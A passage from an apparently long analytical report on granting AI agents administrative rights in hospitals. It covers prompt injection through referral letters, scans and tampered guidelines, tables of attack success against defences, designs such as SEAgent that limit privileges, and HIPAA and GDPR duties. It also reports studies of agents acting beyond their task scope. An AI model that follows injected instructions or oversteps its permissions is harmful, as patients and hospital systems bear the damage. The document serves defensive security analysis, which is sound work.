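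The objection is weaker when applied to overreach, because a model that gets better at completing tasks doesn't necessarily get better at staying within them. In the UK institute's test, the newer and more capable model went out of scope more than four times as often as the older one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the figures count completed attacks, so some of the difference may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to stray. Greater skill would still concern a hospital, because an agent that can finish an unrequested action is more dangerous than one that starts it and fails.

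Clinical tests give some further reason to treat completing tasks and respecting limits as separate abilities. Besides task success, Tang and Wang scored each run from 0 to 1 on whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope, worked on the right patient, protected private information and respected other such limits. On 135 administrative tasks, such as insurance authorisations, run without the added software layer, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest success rate of the eight models and the lowest score for respecting limits. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest success rate and the best score for limits, so higher capability doesn't seem to make a model consistently better or worse at respecting them.

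The added layer improved GPT-5.5's success on the PhysicianBench tasks but left its score for respecting limits almost unchanged, at 0.51. Such scores are rough because they combine several kinds of lapse and depend partly on automated judges. When Tang and Wang planted violations to test their method, it identified them correctly only about half the time.

To justify giving a model an administrator's account, a hospital would need evidence that the model reliably stays within its task in the hospital's own systems. Developers may yet find ways to train such models, but neither the clinical benchmarks nor the overreach studies provide that evidence. The benchmarks run on researchers' servers, and no clinician reviews an order before it is graded. In practice, a clinician may catch some of the wrong orders or may sign them without noticing. The overreach studies involve simulated targets,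 participants who were trying to cause trouble, and a single reported intrusion. None of them includes a count of the ordinary hospital tasks that agents completed without incident, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a hospital's agent would act beyond its task.

A hospital could start to measure how often an agent acts wrongly or beyond its task, at little risk, by giving it permission only to read charts and prepare drafts. The hospital could then count the drafts that clinicians correct and the requests that the record system refuses because they exceed the agent's permissions. The corrections would give a minimum for wrong actions, since reviewers miss some. The refusals would show how often the agent attempted something outside its task, and the system would block those attempts before they could do harm.

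## Instructions hidden in what the model reads

A trial of an agent shows only how it acts on the text it receives during the trial, and an attacker can write other text to make it act wrongly. In prompt injection, someone places text where a model will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction. An attacker who succeeds gains some use of the model's rights without an account or password. This can happen through the letters, messages and notes that a hospital's model reads, which is the third premise in the argument against administrative rights.

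### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into something a machine can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to the files in that directory.

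The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its authority to do something they have no permission to do. Hardy traced the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Hardy's remedy was the "capability", a token that identifies a file and grants permission to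 use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user with no rights over the billing records could not make the compiler write to them.

Suppose an outside clinic sends a referral letter, a clerk scans it into the chart, and an agent reads it while preparing for the patient's appointment. The clinic controls what the letter says but has no authority over the hospital's orders or accounts. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) uses the term "authority mismatch" for the same situation on the web, where the author of a page controls its content but has no right to redefine the task of an agent that reads it. The same is true of a patient who sends a message through the hospital's website or fills in a form.

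A letter containing hidden malicious instructions might cause an agent that can only read one chart and prepare drafts to produce a false draft. If the agent has a domain administrator's account, the same letter might lead it to reset passwords across the hospital. Agents that can read and act are already common in research. The agents Liu and colleagues tested on PhysicianBench could read clinical notes and create medication orders, referrals and messages to patients.

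A language model is also easier to confuse than the compiler was. The Tymshare user could mislead the compiler only through a file name, but any sentence in a chart may affect a model's next tool call.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the person using the model types the instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of the risks in health systems, gives the example of a user who gets a poorly secured model to list every patient with HIV. If the agent works under that user's account, the record system should refuse to show anything the user has no right to see. If the agent has wider rights than the user, the user gains access the hospital never granted.

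In indirect injection, the attacker puts an instruction in something the model reads while working for someone else. The clinician who asked for a summary has done nothing wrong and may never see the instruction. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, also distinguishes direct attacks, which appear in the clinical question, from indirect ones, which appear in documents that the software looks up, such as a tampered guideline update. An indirect attacker only needs a way to get text into something the model will read, not a login to the model.

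Developers have found both kinds hard to prevent because instructions and data reach a model as one stream of text. The stream may contain the developer's instructions, the physician's request, the chart and the results of earlier tool calls. A well-written database program sends its command separately from the patient's name, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can put markers around the chart and train the model to treat the text between them as data, but this only makes the model less likely to follow an instruction there.

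Users also often want a model to follow instructions it finds in the text it reads. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation. Similarly, a hospital agent would be of little use if it ignored a discharge letter that asked for a repeat potassium test in a week. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a useful instruction differs from an attack in where it came from and how much it changes the task. Current agents often have no reliable information about where text came from.

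Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that any defence that relies on the model's own judgement can be guaranteed to work. Even if a model correctly refuses a forbidden action 99% of the time, an attacker can search for wording that falls in the other 1%.

### Experiments with medical models

An early medical study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), hid instructions in images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients. It tested four models with 594 attacks that told them to report healthy tissue, some in text too small or faint for a person to notice easily. The attacks raised the share of lesions missed from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hospitals have long since had access to better models, but hidden instructions can still reach them through images, because patients often bring scans from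 outside providers on a disc.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) report the highest success rates for these attacks in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, covering 12 scenarios. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injected instruction (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without one. The researchers then tried to get three leading models of the time to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

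This study is weaker evidence about instructions hidden in charts than it appears. The researchers' software added the injected text to the patient's own message, as malicious code in a web browser might do, so the models received it where instructions normally arrive. The test of leading models also used one scenario and only 15 attacked conversations.

Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, tested whether models could recognise tampered reference material. They wrote 500 hospital cases, gave 21 models two guideline excerpts for each, one authentic and one with a single harmful or misleading change, and had the models choose the more trustworthy excerpt. The models chose the tampered one in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the change affected safety, such as a deleted allergy warning or a wrong dose, they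 chose it in 54% to 62% of cases.

The order of the excerpts mattered more than their content. The models picked the authentic excerpt 82.3% of the time when it came first and 36.7% of the time when it came second. Only one of the ten types of change inserted an instruction, so most of the study measures poor judgement of sources rather than prompt injection in the strict sense. The preprint's figures for each type of change may also be unreliable, because the counts behind them add up to about 12,000 decisions instead of 10,500.

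Discussion among several agents gave little protection against a planted passage in tests by Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), because every agent had read the same passage. Their paper, *The Model Knows Better*, tested two systems in which several agents discuss a patient and reach a joint decision. They added one passage to the record that argued for a wrong answer to a medical exam question, then counted how often a system that had been right without the passage switched to the attacker's answer. With Llama-3.3-70B as the underlying model, one of the systems switched in 61% of cases, compared with 52% for a single model working alone. With Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 27% and 29%.

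All of these rates apply only when the hostile text reaches the model. None of the researchers measured how often anyone plants such text in a real chart, so a hospital can't read the figures as the share of its patients at risk.

### Asking the model to resist

Developers can try to make a model ignore injected text by warning it, marking the untrusted parts, filtering its input or training it differently. Sakib and colleagues compared several of these defences on the same exam questions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against MDAgents, one of their two multi-agent systems, averaged over eight kinds of attack.

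| Defence | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| A warning in the model's instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Markers around the patient record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2, a filter that rejects suspicious records | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| PromptArmor, a filter that removes suspicious text | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | Not tested | 54.7% |
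| A separate check of each clinical judgement | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The warning and the markers gave Llama almost no protection. The specially trained model resisted attacks only slightly better, and its accuracy without an attack was lower, at 62% compared with 81%. The filters helped more but missed text that looked like ordinary clinical writing. For example, a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists contained no command for a filter to detect. This attack succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even against the best existing defence.

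Sakib and colleagues designed the check in the last row. It separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from other people's conclusions about them. A model then judges whether the findings support each conclusion, and the software removes unsupported conclusions before the system decides again. The researchers got the idea after asking models that had followed an injected passage to assess that passage separately. The models rejected it 84% to 89% of the time.

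Such a check could make a hospital's drafts safer, but it still relies on a model's judgement. It worked less well on MPIB, where the systems had to write free-text recommendations. Harmful answers there fell from 27–33% to 12–20%. It also wouldn't help much with an agent that maintains servers, since an instruction to delete a file can't be checked against patient findings.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

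The other approach is to assume that an injection will sometimes work and to withhold the access needed to do serious damage. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) used invented patients to compare two designs of an application that writes medical reports. In the baseline, one agent had every tool and all the data, and the user's computer held a copy of the text that the application was about to send to the model. The redesign divided the work among several agents, each with only the tools and data for its part. It assembled the text on the server and blocked any call to a tool not on the agent's list.

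Kearns wrote 20 attack scenarios for each of three routes and ran them against five small commercial models, 500 trials in all. Attacks through reference records that the application looked up succeeded 31% of the time in the baseline and 10% in the redesign. The success rate for attacks through free-text fields in the chart fell from 42% to 25%. Users who altered the request on its way from their own computer succeeded 59% of the time in the baseline. The redesign closed that route completely because the server no longer used the text that users could alter.

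The results depended heavily on the attacker's goal. For attacks with goals outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 2.5%, and none of them obtained a patient's record from the redesigned system. But for attacks that used the chart's own fields to change the reported Covid-19 result, the success rate fell only from 76.7% to 73.3%. As with the wrong potassium dose, the agent's task already gave it the permission needed to cause the error.

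In six of the trials where the redesign prevented a misuse of tools, the model still produced the call that the attacker wanted, but the tool list kept the software from running it. Kearns also included a filter that compared incoming text with known attack phrases, but it rejected only two of the 20 chart-field scenarios. Two of the scenarios that passed the filter looked like physicians' notes and succeeded against every model in both designs.

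Report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5% with the redesign, although a typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report. Kearns changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell which helped most. He also ran each scenario only once per model and design, scored the results alone, and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the outcomes. The gap between 2.5% and 73.3% is probably too wide for these weaknesses to explain.

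A hospital can also limit the damage by restricting the outside addresses the agent's machine can contact, or by having a clinician approve each order.

### A worked case of enforced rules

A list of permitted tools stays the same whatever the agent has just read. An agent may need to read outside letters for one request and place orders for another, and the danger arises when a letter causes it to place an order. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that tracks this connection using mandatory access control, in which fixed rules outside a program determine what the program may do.

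Someone first labels every tool by whether it deals with local data, an outside source or a physical device, and whether it reads, writes or executes something. The labels also record how sensitive the action is, whether the results are personal, and whether they may contain unverified text. Databases and other agents get similar labels.

SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between the user, the agents, the tools and the databases. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path that led to it against its rules. One rule blocks write and execute actions of moderate or high sensitivity if unverified outside text came earlier on the path. Another stops an agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

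Ji and colleagues give the example of a text message that tells the agent reading a phone's messages to have an app removed. That agent passes the request to a second agent, which controls the phone's settings and has the right to remove apps. The second agent is a confused deputy if it removes the app, because the sender of the message has no such right. SEAgent blocks the removal because its graph shows that the request began with the message, so it doesn't need to check whether the wording looks suspicious.

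SEAgent stopped every attack on two benchmarks, including AgentDojo, a general benchmark of injection attacks. Against an unprotected agent, 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Ji and colleagues wrote the rules with these types of attack in mind and had people check the labels, so the results show that the rules work when the labels are right. A hospital with hundreds of tools and interfaces would have to label them correctly and keep the labels up to date.

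The researchers used API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks with no attacks, to measure any loss in performance from using SEAgent. The table gives the percentage of tool calls that were correct. In the single-request version, each task arrived as one message. In the conversation version, SEAgent also used a memory component that selects which earlier exchanges the agent can see.

| Tools needed | Single request, unprotected | Single request, SEAgent | Conversation, unprotected | Conversation, SEAgent |
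|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

In the conversation version, the average over all tasks was 68.3% with SEAgent and 73.0% without it, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. The loss on two-tool tasks is large, however, and many hospital jobs, such as reading a result and then placing an order, need two tools. SEAgent blocked no legitimate two-tool task in the single-request version, so wrongly blocked calls don't explain the smaller loss there.

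It did wrongly block two longer tasks in which the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would let these tasks through, but also an instruction that someone had planted in an article.

A hospital would face that choice constantly, because a referral letter is unverified outside text but also the proper basis for many orders. Labeling letters as unverified makes the rule block legitimate orders, while labeling them as trusted removes the rule's protection against a hostile letter. SEAgent can ask the user instead of blocking the action, but this moves the decision to a clinician who may be busy. It also allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Kearns's redesign blocked everything not on its list.

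Rules of this kind work poorly for agents with administrative rights. SEAgent's labels apply mainly to whole tools, and a command line is a single tool that can list a folder or erase a database. If a hospital labelled the command line as highly sensitive, the agent could not run any commands after reading anything from outside. SEAgent also lets the hospital write rules that recognise dangerous commands by their text, but there are many ways to write a command that deletes a file. An agent with a few narrow tools is much easier to protect.

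### Whether hospital text can be trusted

Attacks through staff notes are likely to be less common than attacks through web pages. Identified employees write most of a patient's chart under their own accounts, and an employee who planted an instruction there would risk dismissal and prosecution.

However, charts contain a lot of text that staff did not write. Patients send messages and fill in forms, other hospitals send letters and scans, and clinicians paste in passages from earlier notes and other systems. When a clinician pastes a passage into a progress note, the record system shows it under that clinician's name. A "written by staff" label that is accurate for the note would then be wrong for the pasted passage.

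Intruders can also take over staff accounts. The attack on Ireland's health service began when one employee opened a spreadsheet. An intruder who takes over a ward clerk's account can normally do only what the clerk can do. If an agent with administrative rights reads the clerk's notes, the intruder may be able to use those rights too, without stealing an administrator's password.

Even loyal employees have limited authority. A nurse, for example, may write a note about a patient's wound but may not create user accounts. A model that treats every staff note as a valid instruction would let staff exceed these limits. Trusting staff to describe patients truthfully does not justify letting their notes control the hospital's servers.

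The objection is weakest for agents that do administrative work, because much of what they read comes from strangers. Server logs often record the user name typed in a failed sign-in. A person with no account at the hospital could therefore write text that reaches an agent reading those logs, and that agent may be running as root.

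## What least privilege means and what the law requires

The fourth premise in the argument against giving models administrative rights is that clinical tasks do not require them. If they did, a hospital would have some reason to accept the risks of granting those rights. To check the premise, a hospital has to compare what a task needs with what an account allows.

### The rule and the reasons for it

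*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines least privilege as the rule that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Engineers now also include a time limit in the term, so each user or program holds only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them.

The main purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it makes sense even where everyone is honest. Saltzer and Schroeder added that it makes misuse easier to investigate. If only four programs can change a hospital's orders, staff who find a wrongly altered order have four programs to check.

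One of their examples is an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people the agent can name, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline may withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. It can do this even if it trusts its reservation agents, because deciding whether to release the list isn't part of their job.

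Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended starting from no access and adding permissions, rather than granting full access and listing exceptions. If an engineer forgets to grant a permission, the program fails and somebody soon notices, but a forgotten restriction may go unnoticed for years because the program still works. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. An account with more access than its task needs may be harmless, but someone should review it and be able to justify the extra access.

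### Least privilege as a comparison of sets

Let T be the set of permissions that a task needs, and G the set that the hospital grants to the account doing the task. Each permission combines an action with the thing it applies to, such as "read this patient's laboratory results". Two differences between the sets matter:

*excess = G \ T (permissions in G but not in T)*

*shortfall = T \ G (permissions in T but not in G)*

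An account follows least privilege when it has every permission its task requires and no others. Extra permissions let the account reach more of the system without helping with the task, while missing ones stop the task or spoil its result. Removing the extra permissions blocks most overreach, but it doesn't prevent mistakes within the task, such as a wrong potassium dose.

The permissions in both sets must specify which records they cover and how long they last. Suppose an assistant drafts 40 discharge summaries a day, one at a time, spending ten minutes on each. The hospital has 500 inpatients and a million charts in its database. The table shows the number of charts the assistant's account can open multiplied by the minutes per day it can open them. The figures are invented for illustration.

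| What the account can open | Charts | Minutes a day | Chart-minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart in hand, while drafting | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| All current inpatients, all day | 500 | 1,440 | 720,000 |
| Every chart, but only while drafting | 1,000,000 | 400 | 400,000,000 |
| Every chart, all day | 1,000,000 | 1,440 | 1,440,000,000 |

Permanent access to the whole database provides 3.6 million times as many chart-minutes as the task needs. A time limit alone removes about 72% of those chart-minutes, while limiting access to current inpatients removes more than 99.9%. The 72% figure overstates the protection a time limit gives, because a program may copy thousands of charts in a few minutes. A hospital can also cap the number of charts an account may open in an hour.

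Time limits are more useful for powerful rights that people need only occasionally. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* cites the Unix command "sudo" and User Account Control in Windows, which let a user use administrative rights temporarily to perform one task.

The comparison is harder when an account can change permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined someone asking whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. To answer, someone must check whether O'Hara has access now, can change who has access, can change who may make that change, and so on. G should therefore include everything an account could obtain by using its own rights. For example, an EMR application administrator whose account cannot read psychiatric notes may be able to give it that right. Administrative rights therefore create a much larger excess than the account's current permissions show.

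### Related ideas that do a different job

**Role-based access** groups permissions by job, so all ward nurses get one set and all billing clerks get another. It is a way of assigning G, and least privilege is a test of whether G is too large. A role that suits physicians may include signing orders and opening any inpatient's chart. An assistant that only drafts summaries would have a large excess if the hospital gave it that role.

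**Separation of duties** divides a risky job so that nobody can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar principle, which they called separation of privilege, citing a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys. A hospital applies the idea when one person prepares a payment and another approves it. If the hospital assigned both steps to one agent, the agent could complete a fraudulent payment even if its account had only the permissions those steps required.

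**Zero trust** is an approach to security in which a system checks the identity and permissions behind every request, including requests from inside the organisation's network. These checks do not narrow an account's permissions. If an agent's account has the right to delete the database, a hospital could verify each of the agent's requests perfectly and still carry out a command to delete it.

An instruction in a prompt, such as "read only the chart of the patient named here", does not change G. The model may comply almost every time, but the record system will still accept a request for another chart. Instructions are worth writing because they can reduce mistakes within the task, but a hospital shouldn't count them as a limit on access.

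### The permissions for a discharge summary

Suppose a patient is going home after five days in hospital with pneumonia. A physician opens the chart and asks an assistant to draft the discharge summary, which tells the patient's other doctors what happened and what they need to do next. The assistant needs to read the following items from this patient's chart, and only while it prepares the draft.

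| What the assistant reads | What the summary uses it for |
|---|---|
| Name, date of birth and record number | Identifying the patient |
| Admission note | The reason for the stay |
| Progress, nursing and consultation notes | The course of the illness and the treatment |
| Reports of operations and procedures | What staff did, and any complications |
| Laboratory results and imaging reports | Main findings, and tests still awaiting results |
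| Medication lists from before, during and after the stay | Which drugs changed, and why |
| Allergies and long-term diagnoses | Warnings for the next prescriber |
| Earlier discharge summaries | Past problems that affect this one |
| Booked appointments and discharge instructions | The follow-up plan |

It needs to write one thing, an unsigned draft of the summary in the same chart. The physician then corrects and signs it.

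The assistant doesn't need to open other patients' charts for this task. A newborn's summary is a partial exception, since it may need the mother's blood group or details of an infection. The hospital can copy those facts into the baby's chart, or grant the assistant access to the relevant parts of both charts.

The assistant also doesn't need administrative rights. It doesn't decide who works at the hospital, so it doesn't need to create or change user accounts. If a department wants a new heading in its summaries, EMR staff can change the template once, so the assistant doesn't need access to the settings. The record system logs each time the assistant opens a chart, so the assistant doesn't need permission to edit or delete logs. It doesn't need a command line either, because a few narrow tools can fetch the listed items and save the draft.

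A vendor's product may need an administrator's account for installation, but the installed program doesn't need to inherit those rights. Installation is a separate task with its own T, and a hospital employee can perform it using administrative rights that can end when the work is finished.

The same reasoning applies to the other clinical jobs hospitals use models for. Physicians summarise charts, write notes and place orders with ordinary clinician accounts, which cannot reset passwords or delete a database. A program that helps with this work has no clear need for more access. The clinical benchmarks also support this, since leading models completed most MedAgentBench tasks with tools that only read and wrote chart data.

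Some clinical tools need more access than a single physician's session provides. A program that prepares summaries overnight has to work with nobody signed in, and may need to read every chart on a ward. It has good reason to use a service account with wide reading rights, but that account doesn't need control over users, settings or servers. The fourth premise therefore holds for clinical tasks, though it doesn't cover jobs such as repairing a server, which may need administrative rights.

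### A task whose needs nobody can list in advance

Discharge summaries resemble one another, so a developer can list in advance the permissions an agent needs to write them. This is harder when a physician asks an agent why a patient's sodium is low. The explanation might be a new drug, a hormone result from six years ago or a head injury that only a scanned letter mentions. Each thing the agent finds affects where it should look next, so nobody can list the necessary permissions before the search begins.

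Christodorescu and colleagues consider it generally difficult to determine which permissions an agent needs. The developer of a phone app picks its permissions from a fixed list, and a reviewer can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed code for its task. In their example, a user tells an agent to post a comment on item 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that item and write in its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the item, the agent needs different permissions.

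The software could clear the earlier material from the agent's input and work out new permissions. This is secure, but the agent loses context that may be useful. If the software keeps the earlier material, untrusted text from the web page may influence the new permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues treat handling this case safely as an open research problem.

A hospital can avoid much of the problem by granting a larger set of permissions that will almost certainly contain T. For the sodium question, that set is permission to read one patient's whole chart. This leaves a small excess, because the agent can also read some irrelevant notes. If the agent needs information beyond the chart, perhaps because other patients received the same faulty infusion, the physician can request wider access, and software outside the model can grant or refuse it.

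This arrangement takes time and effort. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that changing permissions during use makes a system much more complex, and that suddenly withdrawing access may disrupt someone's work. But uncertainty about what an agent needs to read does not justify letting it delete charts. The method helps less when nobody can find a larger set of permissions that is safe. For example, an agent looking for the cause of a server fault may need any of hundreds of commands, some of them destructive.

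### A summary that becomes unsafe because access is too narrow

A hospital can also restrict access too much. Suppose it bars the discharge assistant from mental health records to protect patients' privacy. One patient takes lithium, which appears only in those records. The assistant drafts a summary that omits lithium and lists ibuprofen among the discharge drugs without a warning. Ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels, and the patient's family doctor has no reason to suspect that the summary is incomplete.

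This account does not follow least privilege as defined above, because it lacked access to the lithium record, which the task needed. But a hospital can't tell from the definition in advance which records will matter, and someone who wants to protect privacy may guess wrongly.

The example also shows a weakness in Saltzer and Schroeder's case for starting from no access. They considered a refusal safe because people would quickly detect it, but it is much less safe when nobody does. An employee who can't open a file will usually complain, whereas a model may write a fluent summary without the missing facts, and the physician who reads it may see nothing wrong.

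The software around the model can partly solve this problem by adding a notice to the draft whenever the record system withholds a category of records. A physician with the right to see those records can then check them. Before using the assistant more widely, the hospital can have it draft summaries twice for a sample of patients, once with narrow access and once with the whole chart, and ask clinicians to count the important omissions. If narrow access causes omissions, the hospital should let the assistant read more of the patient's chart.

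Letting an assistant read more documents also adds risk, because someone could hide instructions in any of them. Restricting the assistant to writing unsigned drafts limits what those instructions can do, so a hospital can be more generous with read access to one patient's record than with any other kind of access.

### The Security Rule

US hospitals must also follow two sets of regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The Privacy Rule governs the purposes for which they may use or disclose patient information, and the Security Rule governs how they protect it in electronic form. Both rules also apply to health plans and to "business associates", such as vendors that handle patient information for a hospital.

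The Security Rule's access control standard, 45 CFR 164.312(a), requires technical controls that allow access "only to those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights" (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, 2003). The rule defines access as the ability to read, write, modify or communicate information "or otherwise use any system resource", so reading a chart and running a command on the database server both count.

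This standard has four more detailed requirements. A hospital must assign each user a unique name or number and have a procedure for obtaining patient information in an emergency. The other two, automatic logoff and encryption, are "addressable", meaning that the hospital must assess whether each is reasonable and appropriate, and adopt it if so. Otherwise it must document its reasons and adopt an equivalent alternative, if one is reasonable.

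The access control standard refers to the access management provision, 45 CFR 164.308(a)(4), which requires hospitals to have policies for authorising access that are consistent with the Privacy Rule. The provision's addressable requirements cover how the hospital grants access and how it documents, reviews and changes each user's rights. HHS's *Controlling Access to ePHI* (2021), a newsletter with no binding force, explains that access management means deciding who should have access, and access control means enforcing that decision. It gives the example of a billing clerk who doesn't need medical images. It also says that firewalls and dividing a network into segments can be forms of access control.

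### The minimum necessary standard

Access policies must be consistent with the Privacy Rule, including its minimum necessary standard. The standard, as reproduced in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, requires reasonable efforts to limit information to "the minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose". It covers uses, disclosures and requests. Broadly, a hospital uses information when its own staff work with it, and discloses it by releasing it to someone outside.

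The standard does not apply to "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment". HHS explains in its answers to common questions that this exception covers disclosures between providers, including requests for them, but not a hospital's internal uses for treatment.

The standard applies when a discharge assistant inside the hospital reads a chart, because the hospital is using the information for treatment. It does not apply when the hospital sends the finished summary to the patient's family doctor, because the hospital is then disclosing information to a provider for treatment. The standard probably does apply if the assistant sends chart text to an outside company that runs the model, since the company is not a health care provider. The Security Rule also requires a written contract in which the company agrees to protect the information.

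Even where the standard applies, it leaves hospitals considerable freedom. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that a hospital's policies must identify who needs access, what categories of information they need, and under what conditions. A hospital may let doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see entire medical records as needed, without reviewing each use, but its policies must state explicitly that the whole record is necessary and explain why. Whole-chart access for the sodium question could therefore comply if the hospital documents its justification.

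### Applying the rules to a language model

The Security Rule's reference to "software programs" dates from 2003, long before hospitals used language models. It still fits an agent, because the software around the model is a program that opens charts. A hospital therefore has to decide what access the program should have and enforce that decision. A prompt instructing the model to stay within its task is not the kind of technical control the standard requires.

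Under the Security Rule, a hospital chooses its security measures in light of its size, its technical infrastructure, the cost of the measures, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks. The rule does not specify how much access is too much or use the term "least privilege", and no provision forbids a hospital from giving a program root or an administrator's account. The claim that HIPAA prohibits administrative rights for models is therefore an inference from the rule's general duties.

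The inference is strong for a discharge assistant, because the hospital would have to defend a serious risk to its charts and systems that brought no clinical benefit. It is weaker for an agent that maintains servers, because such an agent might need some administrative rights to do its task.

Applying the minimum necessary standard to an assistant takes more interpretation, because the guidance concerns "persons or classes of persons" who need information for their jobs, and a program is neither. A hospital could treat the assistant as the physician's tool, with access to whatever that physician may see, or write a separate, narrower policy for it. Both readings tie the assistant's access to patient care, so neither supports giving it control of user accounts. The standard limits only information, so protection against a program that alters charts or shuts down a server comes from the Security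 Rule, which also requires hospitals to protect the integrity and availability of records.

### The position at the end of 2026

HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), they take effect on 19 January 2027, and organisations must meet most of the requirements by 19 July 2027.

In 2021, HHS proposed exempting some care coordination and case management from the minimum necessary standard. As late as July 2026, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, listed an exception for disclosures involving health plans among the changes the final rule might include. The final rule left it out. Another article in the National Law Review reports that public comments persuaded HHS that the exception would erode confidence in the privacy of health information and make people less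 willing to seek care. A health plan that uses an agent to coordinate members' care must therefore still limit the information it uses.

The final rule also mentions software "such as super intelligence (SI)" for answering people's questions about privacy notices, as long as they can speak to a knowledgeable employee instead. This narrow use doesn't settle what access a model should have to patients' charts.

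The November changes did not amend the Security Rule. HHS proposed separate, extensive changes to that rule in January 2025, and they were still pending at the end of 2026. The government's autumn regulatory agenda lists July 2027 as the expected publication date, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. For now, hospitals connecting models to their records must meet the existing Security Rule, and they may have to revise their controls later.

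In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes similar duties in broader terms. Article 5 requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a duty known as data minimisation. Unlike the US standard, this duty has no built-in exception for disclosures between providers, so it applies when one hospital sends a summary to another. Article 25 requires systems to process only the necessary data by default, and Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk. These articles don't mention least privilege or prohibit administrator accounts for software. But a hospital must be able to demonstrate that it complies with Article 5, which would be hard if an assistant that drafts one patient's summary could open every chart.

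## On whose authority the model acts

After a hospital lists the permissions a discharge assistant needs, it must still decide whose rights the record system will check when the assistant opens a chart. The assistant's credential may carry the signed-in clinician's authority or belong to a service account. The hospital could also give the assistant its own identity and have a named person delegate authority to it.

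### Three arrangements

| | Clinician's authority | Service account | Own identity, with delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | At most what the clinician can reach | Whatever the account permits, whoever is asking | Only what both the agent and the delegating person may do |
| What the log shows | The clinician, perhaps with the application's name | The account, but not the person who asked | The agent and the person it acted for |
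| How it typically fails | The agent misuses the clinician's wide rights, and the clinician gets the blame | A user obtains information they have no right to see | The delegation is too broad or lasts too long |

Suppose a physician asks an assistant about a patient's kidney function. If the assistant uses the physician's access rights, it can open only the charts that the physician can open, and a ward clerk who uses the same assistant gets only a ward clerk's access. Epic advises developers to use the signed-in user's token whenever one is available, because Epic's software can then check that user's rights.

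A physician may be able to open any inpatient's chart and order most drugs. If an agent works under the physician's account, a hidden instruction could lead it to use those rights. An investigator who later finds the physician's name in the log may be unable to tell whether the physician or the agent opened a chart.

When an assistant uses a service account, the record system checks the account's rights instead of the user's. An assistant that serves the whole hospital would need an account that can read almost every chart, so a receptionist might use the assistant to get a colleague's HIV result that the receptionist isn't allowed to see (a "confused deputy" problem). Epic warns developers who use such an account that they need their own strong controls over what each user can do through it.

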